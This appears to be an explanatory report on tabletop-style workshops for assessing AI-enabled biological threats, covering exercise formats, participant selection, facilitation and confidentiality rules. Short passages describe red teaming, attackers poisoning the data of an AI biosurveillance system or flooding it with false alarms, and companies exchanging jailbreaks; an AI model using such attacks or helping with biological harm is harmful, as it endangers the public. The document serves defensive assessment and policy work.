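# Tabletop-style workshops for assessing AI-enabled biological threats

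## What is a tabletop-style workshop, and why is it used for AI-enabled biological threats?

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say how they would respond to an invented situation as it unfolds. A tabletop-style workshop uses the same format to produce an assessment, a ranking or a plan rather than to train staff. In the last few years, policy institutes, universities and non-profit organisations have used these workshops to examine AI-enabled biological threats. Such a threat is the deliberate or accidental release of a harmful biological agent that artificial intelligence (AI) helped someone to plan, design or make.

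In one example from RAND, an American policy research organisation, a virus generated by an AI model escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, and several states and non-state groups start racing to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises using this scenario, with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. The scenario belongs to a series on advanced AI, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the series' common format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. Some groups play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.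 Other groups speak from their own experience. After an expert briefs them, participants ask questions, debate what the events mean and, in the committee version, agree on advice to the President. They then repeat the discussion for a second stage of the scenario.

Most organisers call such a stage a move (RAND calls it a "turn"), and each move has its own date, facts and questions. An inject is new information that the organisers hand out during a move, such as an invented news bulletin. Notetakers record the discussion, and the organisers use it to write an after-action report, which describes the exercise and their conclusions.

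### Four discussion formats

American emergency planners have standard terms for these meetings. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) is the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its main distinction is between exercises in which people start a real-time response, such as opening communications or mobilising crews, and exercises in which they only talk. Discussion exercises come in four formats.

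| Format | What participants do | What organisers want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations or panels, with limited interaction | A common understanding of plans, authorities or ideas |
| Workshop | Work on one specific issue, often in breakout groups | A product, such as a plan, a procedure or an agreement |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss problems that a facilitator puts to them within a scenario | Strengths, gaps and proposed changes to plans or policies |
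| Game | Make decisions under set rules, often in two or more teams | An understanding of which decisions matter and what follows from them |

Workshops can look like seminars, but they involve more interaction and focus on building a product, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a page of FEMA's training material. A game adds rules to the scenario, and its players' choices have consequences, which the designers either script beforehand or work out during play.

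A tabletop-style workshop combines the scenario of a tabletop exercise with the set output of a workshop. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot by researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Texas A&M University. The pilot tested "violet teaming", a method that pairs red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points) with blue teaming (devising the defences) and also considers the people and institutions around the technology. Groups of four or five first acted as a Defense Department advisory committee and chose the AI capabilities that would most improve biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of samples for dangerous organisms. They then played well-funded attackers deciding whether those same capabilities were worth acquiring. In the last session they became government programme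 managers, who had to put the capabilities into service despite the weaknesses they had just found. Each session gave participants a story, a role and constraints, and required them to produce a set output for use in the next.

Other meetings are close to pure workshops. In January 2026, RAND and its partner Helena gathered 22 people in Washington for two days and divided them into small teams to develop ways of reducing the risk, with preliminary roadmaps for carrying them out (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, 2026). The June 2025 roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) had more than 50 experts but no invented situation, so it falls outside the definition, though it is a useful record of what specialists think. Organisers' labels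 don't reliably show a meeting's format. RAND's researchers use "game" and "exercise" for the same sessions, and FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) calls a very similar event a "simulation".

### What the exercise is for

Emergency managers usually run tabletop exercises to train the participants or to improve a plan. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes training sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in an invented AI crisis. The organisers wanted the officials to engage practically with risks they might otherwise only read about in briefing papers.

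A tabletop exercise can test a plan only if one already exists. For example, a ministry with a plan for outbreaks can talk it through against a scenario and discover that two departments each expect the other to alert the hospitals. FEMA also asks evaluators to compare performance with objectives the planners set beforehand, record strengths and weaknesses, and track corrections until they are made.

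Assessing a threat is different, because there may be no plan to check and little agreement on what the problem is. RAND had a method for this, called "The Day After", long before the current interest in AI. Its researchers applied it to nuclear proliferation and later to information warfare, where the stated aim was to frame and analyse the problem (RAND, *Strategic Information Warfare*). The exercises on advanced AI grew out of that work. In each run, Smith and colleagues look for the issues that participants struggled to understand, the capabilities they wished they had, and the response plans, or "playbooks", that should be written in advance.

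Workshops on AI-enabled biological threats mostly have this third aim, which changes what counts as a result. Testing a plan can show that it fails. In a threat assessment, the organisers invent the scenario and collect informed people's reasoning about it, and there is no correct answer to check that reasoning against.

### The AI systems and the route to harm

Two kinds of AI system recur in the scenarios. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design biological molecules or systems. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) gives protein design tools, which researchers use to search for new medicines, as the classic example.

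Language models and design tools raise different concerns. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable spoke of lowering barriers and raising the ceiling. A language model may lower barriers by giving more people access to knowledge and troubleshooting, while a design tool may raise the ceiling by extending what an already skilled group can attempt. This distinction may not last, since Severance and colleagues expected developers to connect the two soon, which would let many more non-experts use the design tools.

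Opinion about the language models has shifted too. In April 2024 FP Analytics, citing preliminary research by OpenAI and RAND, said that chatbots gave an attacker little that was not already on the internet. It saw a more serious long-term risk in design tools, most of which were then either closed to the public or hard to use without deep expertise. By contrast, the foreword to the 2025 report by Severance and colleagues cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that its latest language model could help a person with a basic technical background develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A scenario based on the 2024 view would be outdated.

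Specialists call what an AI system adds "uplift", which *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) uses to mean the measurable gain in a person's ability to cause biological harm with AI assistance, compared with what the same person could do without it. The comparison matters because a person without the AI system still has search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Even if a chatbot's transcript looks alarming, it provides little uplift when it correctly explains information available in any library.

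Uplift is hard to quantify. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable attributed this to uneven biological data, differences between settings, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers acquire by doing and rarely write down. One expert pointed out that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Uplift trials try to measure uplift by comparing people working with and without AI help, while scenario writers have to assume how much there is.

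Causing harm also takes more than a design. An attacker has to plan, acquire materials and equipment, and produce the agent before releasing it, and detection and response come afterwards. An accident needs no hostile intention, but the agent still has to exist physically before it can escape. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* separates planning from physical work. Participants in the FP Analytics simulation focused on the same transition. They reasoned that AI alone cannot produce a pathogen, so they wanted checks where digital information becomes a physical product, especially screening of orders for synthetic DNA. AI companies can guard against harm near the start of this process, DNA suppliers in the middle, and health services after a release.

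### From biodefence drills to AI scenarios

Fear of biological attack was part of American exercise doctrine from the start. The preface to the doctrine's first volume, the Office for Domestic Preparedness' *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2003), recounts that in 1998 Congress, concerned about chemical or biological terrorism, authorised the Attorney General to help state and local safety personnel with training, equipment and exercises. The best-known early biodefence tabletop is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit organisation, later ran a series of exercises with the Munich Security Conference. As late as February 2022, the culprit in the scenario was a hostile state, and the published summary did not mention AI.

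On 16 and 17 May 2023, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Laurel, Maryland, held an exercise that falls between those outbreak scenarios and the AI ones. APL's partner was the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates warnings about digital threats to organisations that work with biology. *Going Viral* (Ratcliff, Sage and colleagues, 2023) reports that several dozen people took part, from public health, policy, cybersecurity, the physical sciences, biotechnology and law. The organisers chose them for their expertise, employer, interest in the subject and attendance at an earlier workshop, and spread the specialisms across the discussion groups.

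The story ran through six episodes, three on each day. During an American outbreak of Nipah virus, for which no licensed vaccine exists, a fictional company wins emergency authorisation for one. A rumour spreads that the vaccine harms one ethnic group. Documents posted online seem to show that the company withheld data, a security flaw is discovered in a commercial laboratory technology, vaccination pauses, and the inquiries grow into a criminal investigation. Invented press statements and social media posts accompanied each episode. About halfway through, the organisers added more material, some of it deliberately confusing. The groups described their reactions and the immediate steps they would take, then compared their answers with those of the other groups.

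The participants' decisions did not alter the story, and nobody scored their proposals against a set of objectives. Johns Hopkins APL presented the exercise as an assessment of the nation's preparedness, but without scoring it was closer to a threat assessment than to a test of a plan. The exercise was most revealing in what it showed to be missing. In the first episode, for example, some groups slightly suspected that a malicious actor was feeding the rumour, but none recommended any step to find out. Ratcliff and colleagues concluded from the two days that responsibility was undefined for most aspects of preparing for and responding to digital attacks on the sector.

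The attackers in that story tampered with data and equipment, and no AI system designed anything. AI-engineered pathogens appeared soon afterwards in the FP Analytics simulation for 24 senior leaders in February 2024 and, a year later, in the fifth exercise of the Munich series, which Severance and colleagues ran for 14 participants.

### Why organisers choose the method

An AI-enabled pandemic has never happened, so there are no past cases for estimating how often one might occur or how governments would behave in it. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* starts from the premise that neither scientists nor policymakers fully understand how capable the most advanced models are, or how much biological harm they might enable at worst. RAND and NTI therefore brought about 25 experts together for a workshop.

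Smith and colleagues make a general argument for using games and exercises when researchers do not yet know which factors matter in a policy problem or how those factors are related. Researchers can watch informed people make decisions about the problem and see what they consider. Smith and colleagues also expect American policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, which makes it worth rehearsing a few. A weakness of the argument is that these exercises show what participants believe to be important, and on a new subject all the participants can make the same mistake.

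Researchers can directly test only parts of an AI-enabled biological threat. A company can check whether its model answers a dangerous question, but nobody may make and release a pathogen to find out whether the whole route from intention to outbreak would work. Workshop participants can discuss that whole route. They can also consider AI systems that do not exist yet, which is one reason Batalis and colleagues favour the method. Batalis and colleagues say it should add to red teaming, safety benchmarks and uplift studies, not replace them.

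The last reason for using a workshop is that the relevant knowledge is spread across different organizations. According to participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, agencies, jurisdictions and private firms share responsibility, and much of the innovation takes place outside government. A developer may know what its safeguards catch but not how long a public laboratory takes to confirm a case. In the violet-teaming pilot, one proposal looked promising until policy specialists explained that it required legal powers the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group rewrote it. Another group worried that an intruder could make a surveillance system show a false test result, and decided that the remedy was to telephone the laboratory and ask.

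Groups playing the attacker also found that the particular AI capabilities they considered would have made an attacker's work slower and more complicated than simpler means would have. This was unexpected because public debate at the time focused on AI as an aid to designing pathogens. Batalis and colleagues credit the format for such insights. They may be right, but they had one pilot and nothing to compare it with, and the same experts might have reached the same view in an ordinary meeting.

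## How is a workshop run, and who needs to be in the room?

The violet-teaming pilot is a good case to follow from start to finish, because Batalis and colleagues focused their November 2026 report on the method and left out most of the technical recommendations. The pilot had three sessions, on usefulness, misuse and implementation, each with about an hour for discussion.

*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) draws on 31 exercises, which provide more evidence about which parts of a design matter than a single pilot can. The researchers and their collaborators ran the exercises with state and local health departments in 13 American states between 2003 and 2006, changing the design as they learned. None involved AI, and 16 were about smallpox. The exercises lasted two to eight hours, with a median of four, and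 had five to 44 participants, with a median of 15. Dausey and colleagues drew their lessons from after-action reports, participants' evaluation forms and discussions among themselves. Their advice is based on experience rather than controlled comparisons, and they call the evidence on good exercise design extremely thin.

### Choosing the question

Nearly every later choice depends on the workshop's aim. Dausey and colleagues first assumed that one exercise could train staff, build relationships between agencies and evaluate a department's readiness. They came to think that organisers should prioritise one of these, because each requires the facilitator to act differently. If participants settle on a flawed response during training, the facilitator should stop and help them rethink it. In an evaluation, that help would change the result the organisers want to observe. In an exercise meant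 to build relationships, pointing out the mistake may embarrass someone in front of future partners.

They also advise agreeing on the issues before writing the story. For a set of exercises on pandemic influenza, they met local officials and agreed on four topics: disease surveillance, extra hospital capacity, non-drug control measures, and the use of antiviral medicines. They then wrote a scenario that covered each topic in turn, with decisions for the participants and prompts for the facilitator. Organisers who start from a dramatic story risk never getting to their question. In a workshop on AI-enabled threats, participants could spend an hour on hospital shortages when the organisers wanted to know which AI safeguards would have helped.

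Batalis and colleagues wanted a wide range of ideas and did not try to measure how risky any particular tool was. They narrowed the subject to pathogen-agnostic biosurveillance, which means looking for any disease-causing organism in a sample instead of testing for a list of known ones. The AI capabilities could be hypothetical but had to respect current technical limits. From this experience, they suggest using the method on technologies that people want despite the risks and that are at a middle stage of development, when there is enough to discuss realistically and designers and regulators can still change course.

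### Invitations and background reading

The pilot's organisers invited four groups of people, each for what they would know. Biosurveillance researchers would know which problems most needed solving. Bioinformaticians, computational biologists, virologists, geneticists and researchers who apply AI to biological data would know what the technology could do and what further progress would require. Government employees, contractors and policy specialists who had run or advised similar programmes would know what goes wrong when an agency tries to deploy one. AI security analysts, biosecurity specialists and experts on terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction would know about attackers and their motives.

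RAND chose participants differently for its exercises on advanced AI. Smith and colleagues started with current and former officials whose most recent job dealt substantially with AI policy. They then added agencies with national security duties that very advanced AI might affect, followed by people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND specialists. They deliberately mixed technical experts with policymakers who were merely interested in AI, since both would probably make decisions in a real crisis. Asking for recommendations is a quick way to find well-informed people, but it also tends to bring in people who know each other and already think the subject is important, which makes it less likely that someone will question the premise.

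Organisers disagree about how much participants should know beforehand. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-hour exercise for the press office of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency. The planners wanted to check whether existing procedures would work, so they sent the 21 participants the scenarios two weeks early, giving them time to consult the manuals and prepare answers. RAND asks for no preparation, so it can repeat the same exercise with many different audiences. Girven, who works on RAND's series, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time.

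RAND and NTI sent out questionnaires before the Paris workshop in February 2025. Organisers can use a questionnaire to learn where participants disagree and to record what they thought before hearing each other speak, which organisers cannot recover from notes of a group discussion.

Participants in the pilot often had to discuss subjects outside their own field, and without shared background knowledge the conversation sometimes wandered or stayed general. Batalis and colleagues recommend an introductory session or fuller reading material. RAND's expert briefings take time out of a two-hour meeting but don't require participants to have done the reading. A group with such mixed backgrounds will probably need some teaching.

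### Groups and roles

The pilot's organisers tried to put at least one person from each of the four fields in every group of four or five. In a group that small, everyone has to contribute. The disadvantage is that when one person makes a claim about the law, or about what a laboratory can do, there may be nobody else in the group who can check it.

Dausey and colleagues found that a wide guest list made exercises more realistic but harder to manage, and that some people were less willing to take risks or make mistakes, depending on who else was there. One solution was to have certain participants, notably the police, join partway through, as they might in a real outbreak. Participants generally disliked this and felt that they learned less about each other's work. Another solution was to split people into groups, often by level of responsibility, and bring everyone together at the end. Dividing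 people by seniority makes sense if junior staff would otherwise keep quiet. For assessing a threat, the pilot's mixture of expertise seems better, because the aim is to combine knowledge that no single profession has.

Organisers can assign roles to individuals or to a whole group. In *Clade X*, a day-long pandemic exercise held by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in May 2018, ten prominent people played US government leaders in invented National Security Council meetings. RAND's committee exercises also assign each person a post. Smith and colleagues ask only for light role-play: participants represent the interests of their post but needn't imitate anyone who has held it. Individual roles let the organisers watch departments disagree. In the pilot, everyone in a group had the same role and worked on a single task, which suits a meeting that has to produce something in an hour.

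The attacker's role is the most delicate of the three in the pilot. People who work on a technology may be reluctant to explain how to abuse it, especially if they suspect the organisers are collecting reasons to restrict it. Batalis and colleagues therefore described all three sessions at the start. They found that participants discussed weaknesses more openly when they knew they would later have a chance to fix them.

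### Moves, injects and decisions

In most scenarios, each new move is set later than the last. The second stage of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, takes place a week after the first. Participants who had been guessing who was behind a cyberattack learn that it came from AI agents outside anyone's control, and they have to reconsider their advice. In the pilot, the second and third sessions examined whatever a group had proposed in the first, rather than following a developing crisis. Several groups went back and changed or reordered their earlier ideas, which they could not have done if the organisers had held three separate meetings.

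A good inject makes participants decide before the facts are certain, as in the Korean exercise. A first test for Ebola comes back positive at 6 a.m., and the confirmatory result is due at 1 p.m. During those seven hours, the press office must decide what to tell journalists about an alarming but unconfirmed result. The planners also prepared three surprises: a mistaken news report, worries about the supply of masks, and the publication of internal information.

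Participants then need a decision to make. Dausey and colleagues advise asking a concrete question, such as whether to close the schools now, setting a time limit, and making sure the group answers before moving on. Otherwise people may leave wondering what they accomplished. In the last move of the NTI exercise, Severance and colleagues asked participants to consider how effective and feasible each proposed safeguard would be and how much it would hinder useful science. Participants then had to recommend adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further. This gives the organisers recommendations they can compare across proposals, which an open discussion rarely does.

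Errors in even minor details can disrupt a workshop. In the public health exercises, an outdated hospital name or a disease that developed at the wrong speed could distract participants enough to take them out of their roles. An outdated description of an AI model would presumably do the same to participants who build such models.

Under the ground rules in the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Situation Manual* (2020), a standard American template, participants accept that the scenario is plausible, and they all receive information at the same time. The plausibility rule prevents a lot of argument when a hospital is testing its outbreak plan, but it is riskier in a threat assessment. If the organisers want to know whether AI would make an attack easier, a scenario that begins with an attack that AI made easier requires participants to assume the answer.

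The pilot's misuse session avoided this problem because the groups playing attackers had to explain specifically how the AI capability would improve their plan, and could conclude that it wouldn't.

Another problem in that session was that groups sometimes spent time debating what to focus on, because the organisers had left some details of the scenario unspecified. Yet Batalis and colleagues say the most valuable and original ideas came from these open-ended discussions, when participants considered possibilities the organisers had not imagined. They conclude that the right amount of detail depends on the aim. An open scenario is better for collecting ideas, while a tightly written one gives every group the same starting point and makes their answers easier to compare. An organiser who wants both could fix the facts every group needs, such as the attackers' resources, and leave the choice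 of method open.

### Facilitation and note-taking

Dausey and colleagues distinguish three levels of facilitation. In seven of their exercises, the facilitator did little more than introduce the scenario and supply updates, and the participants ran the discussion. In 13, the facilitator led throughout with questions and prompts. In the other 11, the facilitator handed over the discussion but stepped in to ask for clarification or to make sure the group covered an essential issue.

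An active facilitator keeps a meeting on schedule and can draw out a quiet specialist, but also influences the result. If the facilitator asks "what about DNA suppliers?" and the after-action report then lists DNA suppliers among the participants' concerns, a reader can't tell who thought of them. Subjects that participants raise unprompted are better evidence of what they consider important. Organisers could easily address this by marking in the notes which topics came from the facilitator.

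Dausey and colleagues also had the impression that outsiders made useful facilitators, because they had no stake in local relationships and their advice seemed independent. They never tried an exercise with local staff alone, so they had no comparison.

It is safer to have a separate notetaker, because a moderator who is steering an argument will miss some of it, and may remember best the points that fitted the plan for the session. RAND assigns one. In the pilot, each group's moderator, who came from the organising committee, led the scenario, answered questions about it and wrote down the main points. The Korean press office also had one manager moderate and take notes, with no separate observer, but it audio-recorded the whole session and later worked from a transcript. A recording is accurate but may make people more guarded.

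Notetaking involves judgement. RAND's notetakers look for capabilities and response plans that participants ask for, and also for ones that the discussion only implies would be useful. For example, if several officials complain that they don't know who launched an attack, a notetaker could record a need for a new investigative team even if nobody proposed one. This is a reasonable method, but it means that some of the "participant insights" in a report will be the analysts' inferences.

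### Debrief and report

At the end of the discussion, participants step out of their roles and review what happened, which emergency planners call a hot wash. Dausey and colleagues asked participants to discuss their strengths and weaknesses and compare the exercise with any real outbreaks they had handled. The Korean planners set aside 50 minutes of their three hours for this review. In the pilot, the organisers held a short debrief after every session to collect observations, clear up questions and ask what was wrong with the scenario. RAND's facilitator asks participants to look back at their first decisions given what they learned later. In some sessions, participants also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to steps that could have prevented it.

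Organisers often ask for written feedback too, which lets participants who disagreed with the group say so. Dausey and colleagues used feedback forms to find out which gaps participants had noticed and what they had found most useful.

Dausey and colleagues warn that participants and facilitators may have less energy in the later stages of an exercise, so a weak response there may not mean weak preparation. In the pilot, the session on implementation came third, after two hours of discussion. Organisers who run several groups could change the session order for some of them, but not in a design like the pilot's, where each session depends on the output of the one before.

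The organisers then write the report and decide what goes into it. In Korea, the planners sorted the suggestions into five areas and three managers approved the final list. Severance and colleagues say that the recommendations in the NTI report are their own and don't necessarily reflect the participants' views. Most reports present findings from the discussion alongside the authors' own recommendations, so readers can easily miss the difference.

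A report may also change nothing. Health departments in the American exercises fairly often identified gaps that earlier exercises or real events had already exposed, but that nobody had fixed because they lacked the time or didn't know how. In response, Dausey and colleagues ended each exercise with a ranking of the problems and a first plan for dealing with up to three of them. Getting changes made is harder for a policy institute, because the people who attend its workshop usually can't order anyone to carry out the conclusions.

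### What the pilot's groups found

The groups playing attackers found the AI capabilities of little use for designing harmful agents, so they turned to targeting the surveillance system instead. They considered data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system relies on) and breaking into the system to create a flood of false alarms, which could distract officials from a real attack or persuade them to stop trusting the system.

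The groups were assessing tools for detecting organisms, and it isn't surprising that such tools are poor at designing them. This finding therefore shouldn't be generalized to AI and biological weapons as a whole. The exercise was useful because it drew attention to the weaknesses of a defensive system that a government might actually build.

In the third session, groups combined technical protections, such as access controls and software that flags unusual activity, with agreements on sharing data and coordination between agencies. Policy specialists explained how limits on data sharing, secrecy classifications and unstable funding affect what a federal programme can do. Their most concrete contribution was the objection about missing legal powers, which led one group to rewrite a proposal that engineers and biologists alone might have sent to the sponsor unchanged.

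### What each kind of participant knows and wants

Experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable favoured layers of defence across both AI and biology, from access controls on models to the screening of DNA orders. No single profession can judge all of these, and each has interests that affect what its members are likely to say.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, know what their unreleased systems can do, which requests their safeguards block and what kinds of misuse their staff have seen. They also have products to sell and a stake in future regulation. In the European exercises on AI safety and cyber misuse, Shamir and colleagues observed that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. A workshop has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a developer's employee may be unable or unwilling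 to answer the most important question. But the employee can still tell the group when an assumption about the models is out of date.

The developers of biological design tools are often academics, whose priorities differ from those of other AI developers. Participants in the NTI exercise pointed out that universities value publishing tools openly, which conflicts with proposals to restrict who can use them. An organiser who invites only one person to represent AI developers will therefore miss the views of one of these groups.

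Biotechnology firms know the commercial side of turning a design into a physical product. A DNA synthesis company sees who places orders, how well its screening works and how much it costs. NTI's participants praised the industry's voluntary standards and noted that companies also had selfish reasons to adopt them, including lower legal risk and influence over future rules. They added that many legitimate suppliers can't afford to look for sophisticated attempts at evasion. A large company that already screens its orders may favour a legal requirement that would cost its smaller competitors more, so it helps to include a small supplier too.

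Laboratory scientists know how often experiments fail and how much depends on practical skill. Several participants in the NTI exercise argued that an AI system might guide someone through a complicated protocol, but the person would still need the materials and the tacit knowledge to use them. Without someone to make this point, a group can treat a digital design as a finished organism. However, scientists have a stake in open data and light regulation, and they judge difficulty largely from work done without the newest AI systems.

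Officials know what the law allows, who controls the budget and which agency has to act first. But they may describe a problem in a way that supports their own agency's case for more money or authority, and they can be wrong about what other agencies will do or expect of them. In the exercises that Dausey and colleagues ran, local health officials generally assumed that federal experts would arrive fairly quickly, and police at a few sites were surprised to learn that transporting laboratory samples was their job. These misunderstandings are a good reason to invite officials from several levels of government, including people who would carry out the response. One participant said their department had tents and beds for an emergency, but "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them".

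### Who has attended

Published participant lists vary a great deal in detail.

| Source | Event | Number of people | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance and colleagues | NTI exercise in Munich, February 2025 | 14, plus two co-chairs | Seven from universities and policy institutes, two from a DNA synthesis company, five others; all named |
| RAND | Workshop with NTI in Paris, February 2025 | About 25 | Government, industry and research institutions |
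| Smith and colleagues | Four Robot Insurgency exercises, from spring 2025 | 50 | 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
| Attal-Juncqua and colleagues | Workshop with Helena in Washington, January 2026 | 22 | AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and "systems thinkers" |
| Shenk and colleagues | Ten Viral Uplift exercises | 119 | Senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts |
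| Batalis and colleagues | Violet-teaming pilot | No total given | Biosurveillance, technology, policy and security specialists |

NTI's participant list is the only one here that names everyone. The two people from industry laboratories were the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and its senior scientist for bioinformatics and biosecurity. The director of a German military microbiology institute and the chair of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, also took part. Nobody came from a frontier AI developer, and the two participants who worked mainly on AI were a consulting firm's head of AI for health, government and defence and the founder of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

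This affects how far readers can rely on some of the exercise's conclusions. The participants broadly agreed that model developers should lead in setting standards and building safeguards, because developers understand their own models better than regulators do. That may be right, but no frontier developer was there to say whether it had the staff, incentives or willingness to do so. The group had better grounds for seeing the DNA synthesis industry as an example to follow, because two people in the room knew the business from the inside, though they also had an obvious reason to present it well.

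AI companies attend government exercises, at least when the subject is their own security. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a tabletop exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. The exercise covered cyber threats, including threats to AI companies, so the firms stood to benefit directly. They benefit less from a biological scenario and may have to defend their product in front of officials.

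Broad categories can hide large differences between groups. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, which concerned a cyberattack rather than a biological threat, one group consisted of 11 current or former officials. Another had 12 people, including 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Both groups played the president's most senior advisers in the same scenario. The first group's discussion is better evidence of how a government might behave, while the second's is closer to a seminar among researchers. A report that combines their views loses this difference.

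"Industry" and "AI researchers" are similarly hard to interpret. An AI researcher may work for the company whose model is under discussion or for a university with no access to it. The Paris event's title described it as a discussion with "AI model developers", but a list of sectors doesn't show which developers came or how many. Organisers could fix this without naming anyone by reporting how many participants worked for frontier AI companies, DNA suppliers, public laboratories and government agencies. If they have promised confidentiality, those numbers may be the most they can publish.

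## What do the confidentiality rules protect, and what do they cost?

The best-known confidentiality rule is the Chatham House Rule. People at a meeting held under it "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant.

The Rule therefore restricts attribution but not the use of what was said. Suppose an engineer from an AI company tells a workshop that a common type of safeguard misses a certain kind of request. Under the Rule, an official may describe the weakness to colleagues, a competitor may study it, and a journalist who attended may publish it, as long as nobody can tell from their accounts who spoke. Anonymity protects the engineer's job, but it doesn't make the weakness any less dangerous. A competitor can also use a trade secret without knowing who disclosed it.

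In a small workshop, it is also easy to identify a speaker by accident. In NTI's Munich exercise, for example, an unattributed remark about running a military laboratory would have identified the German institute director. AEA's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a trade association's handout for conference delegates, reprints Chatham House's answers to common questions. According to these answers, people may not identify a speaker even by implication, and the list of participants should stay within the meeting.

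Participants promise to follow the Chatham House Rule, but the penalties for breaking it are weak. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* allows the institute to expel a member who breaks the Rule, or to bar a non-member from future events. The institute takes no responsibility for breaches at meetings hosted by others, where the likely penalty is losing the organisers' trust. The code also advises hosts to record the agreement in writing and to read the Rule out or send it in advance, because some participants won't know what it means. Chatham House uses the Rule at only a small proportion of its own meetings and holds most of them on the record.

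### Restricting the content as well

Organisers who want to protect what people say, and not only who said it, need further restrictions. Chatham House's stricter option is to go off the record, which means nobody may use the information for publication. Organisers who have to produce a public report can hardly do this for the whole workshop, but they could do it for one session, such as a developer's account of a recent attempt at misuse.

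A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to pass on specified information, and the owner of the information can sue anyone who breaks it. Such a contract suits trade secrets and unreleased AI models, because the owner can define in advance what is confidential. It works less well for a dangerous idea that comes up during the discussion, because the contract may not cover the idea and a lawsuit can't make people forget it.

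Other measures limit who hears the discussion or what record remains. Invitation-only attendance lets the organisers choose the audience but doesn't control what the audience does later. If a session isn't recorded, there is no audio file to leak or hand over to a court, though participants can still remember what they heard. The lack of a recording also removes the best way to check the organisers' summary.

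Classified meetings protect their content most strongly, because the law punishes disclosure and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may attend. But this excludes most academics, many company employees and nearly all foreign participants, so the workshop loses much of the mix of expertise it was meant to bring together. Its conclusions may also never reach the AI developers and DNA suppliers who would have to act on them. National security institutions don't always classify their workshops. The Center for Global Security Research's *Biosecurity 2026* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The participants came from policy, military, academic and technical communities, including the private sector.

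AI companies have also built a confidential channel among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three categories:

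- flaws in a model, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with developing biological weapons.

A company that receives such information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Chatham House Rule, by contrast, lets listeners use the content of a discussion for any purpose.

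*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful biological work. Outsiders have only the Forum's own account of these results. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that enforcement is unclear because the full agreement isn't public.

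The agreement could also keep information out of a workshop. An employee of a member company may have learned something relevant from a competitor through the agreement, and it isn't clear that the permitted uses include telling outsiders. The other participants might take the employee's silence to mean that there was nothing to report.

### Competition law and public records

When several AI developers attend the same workshop, competition law limits what they can agree to. It forbids rivals from fixing prices, dividing up customers or otherwise agreeing to restrain trade, and a concern for safety doesn't automatically excuse them. Discussing how a safeguard fails is unlikely to create legal problems. It would be much riskier for the companies to agree on when to release their next models, or for DNA suppliers to agree on how much to charge customers for screening. Keeping such an agreement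 confidential doesn't make it lawful, and may make it look worse.

Chatham House says that its Rule isn't meant to conflict with competition law and that hosts may need legal advice. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share before its members signed the agreement. A workshop organiser can take simpler precautions, such as having a lawyer check the agenda and asking the facilitator to stop any discussion of prices or product plans.

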